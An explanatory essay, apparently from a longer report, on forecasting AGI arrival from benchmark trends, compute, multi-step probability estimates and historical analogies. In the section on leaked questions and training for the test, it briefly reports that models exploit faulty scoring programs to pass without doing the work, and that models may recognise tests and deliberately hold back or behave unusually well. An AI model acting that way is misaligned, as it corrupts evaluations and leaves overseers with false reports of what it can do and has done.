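Even an accurate time horizon would describe only the kind of task that METR uses, which is self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most real work. The contractors also start without knowing the project, so they probably take longer than a professional who does similar work every day. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a newcomer than by an experienced employee.

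Horizons also differ widely between fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The method may not work at all on some collections of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need, and the METR author who reports this result doesn't know why price doesn't predict the model's success.

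METR's November update tried to include work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward because it may take months to find out whether it was good.

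Data from inside the AI companies suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's chart with how often AI succeeds at research tasks at OpenAI and Google. The chart-based estimate for the best system in September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

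Those ratios probably overstate the disagreement. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it isn't a METR measurement. A researcher who knows a project may also do in minutes what would take one of METR's contractors hours, so the two horizons measure human time differently. The internal horizon is also much longer at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Still, only very large errors could fully explain a factor of more than a hundred, and Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an AI can take over from an employee. Outsiders know less about Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration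 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, bases its index on item response theory, a statistical method that can compare students who have taken different exams. The method gives every AI system an unknown ability and every benchmark an unknown difficulty. A system's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two, along an S-shaped curve like METR's. Epoch AI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the systems' actual scores.

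As a simplified example with an invented unit, suppose system A scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one. On a standard logistic curve, that makes the new benchmark two units harder. System B takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so it is two units more capable than A, and the curve predicts that it would score about 88% on the old benchmark. With enough overlaps of this kind, the index can compare systems released years apart, even when any single benchmark would be too hard for the older ones or too easy for the newer ones.

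Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous best. Epoch reported a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the gaps between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. A score of 174 is therefore not a percentage or a multiple of human ability. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off of combining many benchmarks, since METR's method can express its results in hours only because it has a human completion time for each task. Epoch can, however, compare scores with past progress. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 represents about four months of progress at that rate, though it doesn't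 measure how many more jobs Fable 5.2 could do.

### Leaked questions and training for the test

A model trained on much of the internet may have already seen a benchmark's questions, or even its answers. Researchers call this contamination. The usual defence is to keep tasks private, as METR does with about 85% of its set. Removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most systems, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

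A leak is only one possible explanation for that drop. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of public AI research problems that involve optimising something, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such problems in general. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR's analyst suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result in a small set. An outsider who saw only the two horizons couldn't tell whether the model had memorised answers, was good at optimisation or had been lucky.

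Training can make a benchmark misleading even if no question leaks. Because automatic grading is practical, developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks too. The benchmarks therefore resemble the training more than they resemble a job. The METR author who lists the method's limits thinks that avoiding this bias completely would require building more realistic training tasks than the AI companies have, which is hard. Models also learn to exploit faulty scoring programs, passing without doing the work. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such cases, and corrects the scores.

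Models may also recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that they have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that deliberately held back would score too low, and a program that checks only the final answer couldn't distinguish this from inability. A model that took unusual care because it suspected a test would score better than it performs in everyday work.

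Saturation makes all of these problems harder to resolve, because fewer unsolved tasks remain for checking a surprising result. It affects newer measures too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, but Astra solved so many of the test tasks that the paper could give only a range, from 8 minutes to an hour.

### No known score for AGI

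Better tests could show more clearly how capable current systems are, but a forecaster also needs to know what score would count as AGI. No one has shown what value of the time horizon or the Epoch index corresponds to AGI. On the score that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, 100% counts as AGI, but only because they define AGI that way.

AI agents may be able to handle the longest human projects without a time horizon of the same length. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that longer projects tend to be easier to divide. Debugging a single failing test may take one person an hour, and adding people wouldn't help much, but a team can split up a month of software development and almost always would split up a project that takes years. If every large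 project can be divided into pieces of two weeks or less, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could in principle handle projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. Could an AI with a three-year horizon replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could it do the whole job alone? The METR author who raises this question says it has no right answer, because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person. The author also sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case no finite horizon would mark its arrival.

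## Turning a trend into a date

Since nobody knows what score would count as AGI, a forecaster who wants a date has to pick a target. The rest is arithmetic. Suppose some measure of AI progress stands at V today, has to reach R, and doubles every d months. Then

months until arrival = d × log₂(R / V)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. If the estimated doubling time is 50% too long, the predicted wait is also 50% too long. Setting the target twice as high as it should be adds only one doubling time, however long the wait is. Over a long wait, the growth rate therefore tends to matter most, and a rough guess at the target may be good enough.

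### A worked example

The AI Futures Project published a very simple model of this kind in August 2026. It tracks coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the model subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. The target is the Automated Coder, the project's programming milestone.

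*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the median estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's three forecasters. He puts uplift at 2x today and 20x for an Automated Coder, and thinks that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

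The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at Kokotajlo's values.

| Changed input | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift of 10x | 3.17 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
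| Required uplift of 100x | 6.63 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

The last three rows use real estimates of present uplift. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4x on average. METR measured between 1.04x and 1.2x in an experiment, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. Few managers would notice whether their engineers were 4% or 20% faster, but the difference moves the forecast by a year because the second speedup is five times the first.

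The evidence for the growth rate is also thin. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to researchers who felt that progress was slower. The surveys also reported different statistics, with a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool in the first and a geometric mean in the second.

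A forecaster with good data must still decide how far back to measure the trend. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Cotra calculated that this trend would lead to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent pace, would have led to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March her guess for December was more than 100 hours.

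### One model and three forecasts

The project's full model replaces the fixed doubling time with a simulation of AI development. It centers on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. The simulation includes trends in chips and research staff, and lets AI speed up the research. To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, the forecasters use coding uplift, METR's time horizon and the revenue of the leading AI company. For the revenue method, they start from the trend that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extend that trend and guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

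The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because an Automated Coder's uplift is easier to estimate than its time horizon or revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be. In a footnote to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

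The final August forecasts, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were as follows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The 10% dates lie within five months of each other, but the 90% dates span 40 years, even though all three forecasters used the same model. Each chose his own inputs and then adjusted the output by hand. Kokotajlo moved his result by only a month, to reflect how closely events had followed the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had also chosen a later date than an earlier model gave for a similar milestone,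 2030 instead of December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again in November.

Much of the spread therefore comes from how far each forecaster trusts the model. If the trend continues, the Automated Coder arrives within a few years, whichever forecaster's inputs are used. If the trend breaks, the model is almost no help in predicting what happens next, and forecasters have to rely on judgement for the decades that follow. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for a later milestone hadn't moved closer together as those dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

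An earlier revision shows how much a forecast can move when forecasters change their opinion of the target. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster measured progress, which led Kokotajlo to cut his doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady four-month doublings, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 is roughly 1.6), though no experiment had measured the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

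### Growth that speeds up or levels off

In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling in Kokotajlo's example takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one. The 4.25 doublings then take 18 months instead of 21, which hardly matters.

Acceleration matters far more over a longer stretch. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of 125 working years. Getting there from 12 hours takes about 14 doublings. If every doubling takes four months, that is nearly five years. If the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the total is about two years and seven months. The AI Futures Project's time-horizon method has an input for this acceleration, and METR (2026) warned in January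 that this input alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, with little data to settle its value.

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, which is absurd if taken literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how such growth could arise and why it would end. If AI helps build its successors, the time between generations may shrink, and growth accelerates as long as it keeps shrinking. But that time is very unlikely to fall to zero. Once it stops shrinking, growth becomes exponential, though still fast, and it eventually levels off if there is a limit to how capable an AI can be.

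Past data can't yet show which of these shapes AI progress is following. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a blogger's reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2, fits four curves to them. One is exponential, two are superexponential in practice, and one levels off. All four fit the past about equally well, but they give very different dates for the 50% time horizon to reach one month or 125 years:

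| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. The blogger added the older data and still found little difference in fit. The reanalysis understates the uncertainty because it treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known.

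A curve that levels off is hard to recognise early because it starts out looking exponential. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is still 99% of its initial value, a slowdown too small for any realistic measurement of AI progress to detect.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data in February and concluded that horizons had grown fastest, in hours gained per month, in June 2025. Later models have exceeded that curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth. GPT-5, released two months after that point, has a horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the ceiling would be around seven hours at most. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours, and even the low end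 of its interval is 8.5 hours. The fit also minimised errors in hours, so the few longest horizons had the most influence on it, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon.

The paper also treats progress as several S-curves multiplied together. In this account, growth came first from larger models and more data, and then, as those gains dwindled, from training models to reason step by step. The overall trend can look exponential as long as each new technique arrives before the last one is exhausted. Ge and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out continued exponential growth, and say that data alone can't exclude either possibility.

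### Biological anchors

Before researchers measured AI time horizons, the most influential forecasts extrapolated computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and then projected when someone could afford that much. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives, and said the real date could be earlier or later.

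The required amount was hard to estimate because nobody had built such a system. Cotra took several guesses from biology and weighted them. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain. The largest counted all the computation in every animal brain throughout evolution, most of it in nematode worms. To estimate when enough computation would be available, she projected the price of computing, the money companies would spend and the efficiency of algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

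Cotra now expects much earlier dates. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, and in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours she said AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the late date mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She came close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they actually became three times as efficient each year. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, equivalent to a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She also wrote that she had spent less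 time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander estimates that it has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. The report's own dates were later and more spread out because it combined many possible requirements, but the comparison shows how much the date depends on the growth rate. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, he got AGI in 2030.

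The strange anchors changed the forecast less than one might expect. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. This is because, at 10.7-fold growth per year, a requirement that is ten times too high delays the forecast date by only about a year.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* rejects this defence. Multiplying rough guesses works well if each is roughly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two will typically give a product that is off by less than a factor of five, because some errors cancel. But if one guess has no connection with reality, neither does the product, and averaging it with other such guesses only hides the problem. The critic thinks the worms should have alerted everyone to this.

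Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the method from the start, partly because he expected new techniques to make its calculations wrong. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he argues that the late dates also did harm by influencing a major funder's decisions. One commenter replies that forecasts based on computing power are bad but better than the alternatives, and that the funder had spent heavily in case AI came soon.

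The corrected date of 2030 doesn't yet show that the method works. In the update, Crox checked the growth rates against what happened. The other half of the calculation, the amount of computation required, is still a guess because nobody can test it until someone trains a system that meets the definition.

### Multiplying many steps

Extrapolation can make AGI look inevitable, since a rising line eventually crosses any target. Some forecasters instead list every step that has to succeed and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

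| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
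| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is low partly because the target is demanding. To count as "transformative AGI", an AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. An expensive AI that could do everything on a computer wouldn't count. On the same estimates, the chance of completing just the first two steps is 24%.

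The other reason is that multiplying many probabilities gives a small result even when each one is high. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give only 11%. This is valid if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities that way. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. If success at the first raises the chance of the second to 90%, both succeed 45% of the time, and someone who multiplied the original figures would be too low by almost half.

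Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and criticized a different report, on the risk from power-seeking AI, for it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They write that their steps allow for many routes to AGI, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Success at earlier steps can make later ones more or less likely. For example, they expect chip factories to be built far faster in a world that already has the algorithms, but they also expect a greater risk of war and regulation.

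Their answer is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they adjusted enough. By the third step, the world already has AI that learns faster than people do. They doubt that such AI would quickly make computing cheaper, because chips are approaching physical limits. A reader who disagrees might raise the third step to 50% and the fifth to 80%. The overall probability would then rise from 0.4% to 2.2%, which is more than five times as high but still small.

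### What the models are good for

A model is most useful for finding the assumption that most affects its result. In the ten-step estimate, that assumption is about running cost. Treating that step as certain would multiply the answer by six, while removing every risk of war, pandemic, depression, regulation and AI-caused delay would multiply it by less than three. The price of computation is therefore the best place to start for anyone disputing the 0.4%.

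In the coding-uplift model, changing the estimate of present uplift can move the date at least as much as changing the doubling time. Larger experiments inside AI companies could narrow that estimate now. Better measurements would probably improve the forecast more than another layer of simulation would.

This only works if the modeller lets the important inputs vary. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra discussed which parts of her model mattered most and let readers change them, but the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that she entered important growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which probably explains the low figure. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test influential AI models as adversarially as researchers test climate and economic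 models, publish how sensitive the results are to each input, and compare predictions with outcomes.

Sensitivity tests vary a model's inputs, so they can't show the effect of an assumption that isn't an input. Simple trend models, for example, rely on the assumption that more of the same kind of progress will eventually reach the target. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders at least estimated a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms would be invented, although they began their explanation of that estimate with "Hard to say."

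## Whether further discoveries are needed

AGI may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Past trends reflect many discoveries, such as more efficient algorithms and step-by-step reasoning. A forecaster who extrapolates those trends therefore assumes that new ideas will keep coming at about the same pace, and that AGI doesn't need a different kind of idea. If AGI does need one, scores on existing benchmarks could keep rising without AGI ever arriving.

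### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge. Because that growth strongly influences human history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. He also concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that thinkers such as Marx who claimed to have one were mistaken (McDonough, 2021, *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*).

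The argument depends mostly on the second step. Anyone who could fully predict a discovery would know its content, and so would have already made it. This means that anyone who could fully describe AI's missing algorithm would already have it. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the farming knowledge of his day and couldn't allow for methods that nobody had invented.

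Forecasters can estimate how often inventions occur even though they can't describe an invention in advance. A patent office can predict roughly how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what inventions they will describe. Similarly, a forecaster can use the rate at which comparable ideas have appeared to estimate the chance that someone will find a missing idea within ten years.

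Popper had a separate objection to relying on such rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished laws from trends, which can change or reverse when their underlying conditions change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, but neither is true of human society. Popper accepted, however, that observing trends is useful and that people can sometimes predict what will happen under stated conditions. His argument is therefore much stronger against an unconditional date for AGI than against a probability that depends on stated assumptions.

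### Atomic energy and powered flight

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to splitting atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine", according to the report in *The Times* that Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes.

Rutherford had good reasons. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei at his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but very few protons hit a nucleus. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, explain that accelerating all the protons took far more energy than the successful collisions released. They also quote a version of the remark in which he limited his claim to the means then available and "present knowledge", which is much easier to defend. According to Backreaction,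 the historian John Jenkin suspects that Rutherford saw a way to release the energy and played it down because he feared a new weapon.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. By his later account, he was crossing a street when he realised how it might be done. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever a neutron split it, a large enough mass could sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day *The Times* printed its report of the speech.

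Szilard didn't know which element could produce a nuclear chain reaction, or whether any could. He wrongly suspected beryllium because the published mass of helium was inaccurate. Other physicists showed little interest. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of uranium fission in 1938, and the first nuclear chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942.

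Five years before anyone made the missing discovery, Szilard had described what it would have to do. Similarly, people who say AI still needs a particular ability may be right about what is missing without knowing how hard it will be to find.

About two years before their first powered flight in December 1903, the Wright brothers were pessimistic about their own work. In the summer of 1901 their new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they couldn't explain why. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur recalling his prediction that people would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech, which appears in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he said he had predicted it would take 50 years. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand.

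*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* uses the thousand-year version, along with Szilard's story, to argue that not knowing when a technology will come is different from knowing that it is far away. The argument doesn't need the exaggeration, since even the 50-year prediction was off by 48 years. Wilbur probably knew as much about the problem as anyone alive. An error in the figures he used to calculate lift looked like a reason to give up until he understood it.

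These stories show that a leading expert can be badly wrong about a technology shortly before it arrives. They don't show how often that happens, because people retell them for the mistake, and nobody collects the cases where an expert said "not in our lifetime" and was right. The history of atomic energy also includes many predictions that were too optimistic. Badash and colleagues quote an American chemist who wondered in 1900 whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and describe newspaper claims a few years later that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world.

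### The long wait for fusion

Fusion power is the usual example of a technology that keeps being delayed. As early as 1920, the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen into helium. Two years later, the chemist Francis Aston said that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back.

Two past forecasts of fusion power did not come true. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* recounts that in 1955 Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion power "within the next two decades". ITER's *When fusion was almost there* reports that Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device in "the next decade or two".

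Later estimates were more cautious. Takeda (2023) found that experts were most pessimistic about a demonstration plant in 2006, when they put it 29.2 years away. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*, Takeda, who also works for a fusion startup, describes it as progress that scientists' expected wait has fallen from 28.3 years two decades ago to 17.8 years. But the wait fell by only 10.5 years over those 20 years, so the expected date slipped by nearly a decade.

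In the 1920s physicists could calculate how much energy fusion would release, but nobody had thought of uranium fission. Yet a fission reactor generated electricity in 1951, as Europhysics News (2011) notes, while fusion power was still many years away in the estimates Takeda reviewed. So a technology that still needs a discovery can arrive sooner than one that scientists already understand in principle, because the engineering can take generations. People who agree on whether AGI needs a new idea could still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

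### Why many researchers doubt that scaling is enough

For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community about whether scaling up current approaches, by training larger models with more computing power and data, would produce AGI. According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents thought success "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the 475 people who took part, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

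That is a large majority, but it isn't a forecast that AGI will come late. A respondent who took "scaling up current approaches" to mean using the same methods with more chips could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030, because AI companies keep changing their methods. A respondent who counted every improvement to language models as a current approach would be answering a different question. The respondents also chose to take part, and few academics can train the largest models. They answered before the gold-medal scores of July 2025 and the mathematical results of 2026.

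The specific gaps that critics name are more informative than the percentage. One is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. An employee can learn from a mistake in January and be better at the job by March, but a language model normally starts each task with the same fixed network, plus any notes its software has saved. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the measure devised by Hendrycks and colleagues because of this weakness.

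Critics also point out that a person can often grasp a new idea from one or two examples, while a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This matters if ordinary work keeps producing situations with few examples to learn from, as work in science and journalism surely does. The usual reply is that AI systems are fast and cheap enough to take over much of people's work even if they learn less efficiently. That is plausible when a system can try something many times quickly, cheaply and safely, but less convincing when each attempt takes a year or could hurt someone.

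The third common complaint concerns reliability, and self-driving cars are the standard example. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a system with human-level abilities must at least be able to drive, so AGI can't come before cars that drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had said such cars would take 30 to 50 years. Brooks had predicted AGI for 2200, and then began using 2300 in talks.

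The argument holds for HLMI, which covers every task, but not for definitions of AGI that leave out physical work. The estimate of 30 to 50 years is also open to dispute. One of Brooks's readers quoted an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of gradual adoption. If that is what Urmson meant, the estimate mostly reflects how long people take to replace their cars. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant full autonomy would take that long.

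Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, said that self-driving was nowhere near done and that people in remote centres still helped the cars more than the public realised. Brooks explains such delays by arguing that good average performance doesn't guarantee good performance in rare cases. That also applies to office work, so this part of the argument holds even if AGI doesn't require the ability to drive.

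### What the mathematical proofs changed

The case for present methods is that they keep working. Sarma and colleagues count growth in computing power and "scaling laws" among the forecasting inputs that carry a real signal. A scaling law relates a model's error at predicting text to the compute used in training:

error = floor + a × C^(−b)

Here C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. If b is 0.05, an illustrative value, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above the floor by about 11%. Developers can therefore estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before they pay to train it. But nobody knows how low prediction error must fall before a model can learn on the job, or whether any reduction would be enough.

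More direct evidence comes from the proofs of major open results, including the Riemann hypothesis, that AI systems produced or helped to produce in autumn 2026. A sceptic can no longer say, as one could a year earlier, that language models help mathematicians mainly by searching the literature and that producing a new proof would be another matter. Some may object that the models only combined existing ideas, but many human proofs do that too, and these problems had been open for decades or longer.

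The proofs are much weaker evidence about the other gaps. A model can find a proof in one long effort, with everything it needs in its notes, so success doesn't require continual learning. Mathematics also has centuries of written work and almost unlimited practice problems that a computer can check, which makes it a poor test of learning from a few examples. Finding proofs doesn't require much reliability either, since a proof checker can reject the failed attempts.

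The unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test of data efficiency, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on them suggest that this gap has narrowed considerably. The model scored much higher with OpenAI's own software, which suggests that better software around a model can sometimes do what critics expected to require a new kind of learning. It is unclear whether that would work for a job lasting months.

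One way to test a supposed gap is to see whether it shrinks as models grow. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the Hendrycks score for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at 0. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these scores are roughly what one would expect if more training improves reasoning and memory needs something else, which could be a deep discovery or a few months of engineering.

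### Putting an unknown discovery into a forecast

A forecaster can include a missing idea without knowing what it is. Suppose that ideas of the necessary importance arrive at random, on average once every ten years, and that AGI follows as soon as researchers have enough of them. The chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/10). Needing more than one makes a large difference:

| Ideas still needed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
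|---|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Two | 9% | 26% | 59% |
| Three | 1% | 8% | 32% |

Now take a sceptic who gives a 20% chance that nothing is missing, a 40% chance that one idea is, and a 40% chance that two are. Assume for simplicity that if nothing is missing, AGI will certainly arrive within ten years. The overall chance within ten years is then

0.2 × 100% + 0.4 × 63% + 0.4 × 26% ≈ 56%

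So a person could agree with the AAAI majority and still think AGI more likely than not within a decade. If the ideas came only once every 30 years, the same sceptic's probability would be about 33%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the invented rate, and history is little help in choosing that rate, because people decide which past ideas were important enough to count only after seeing what they led to.

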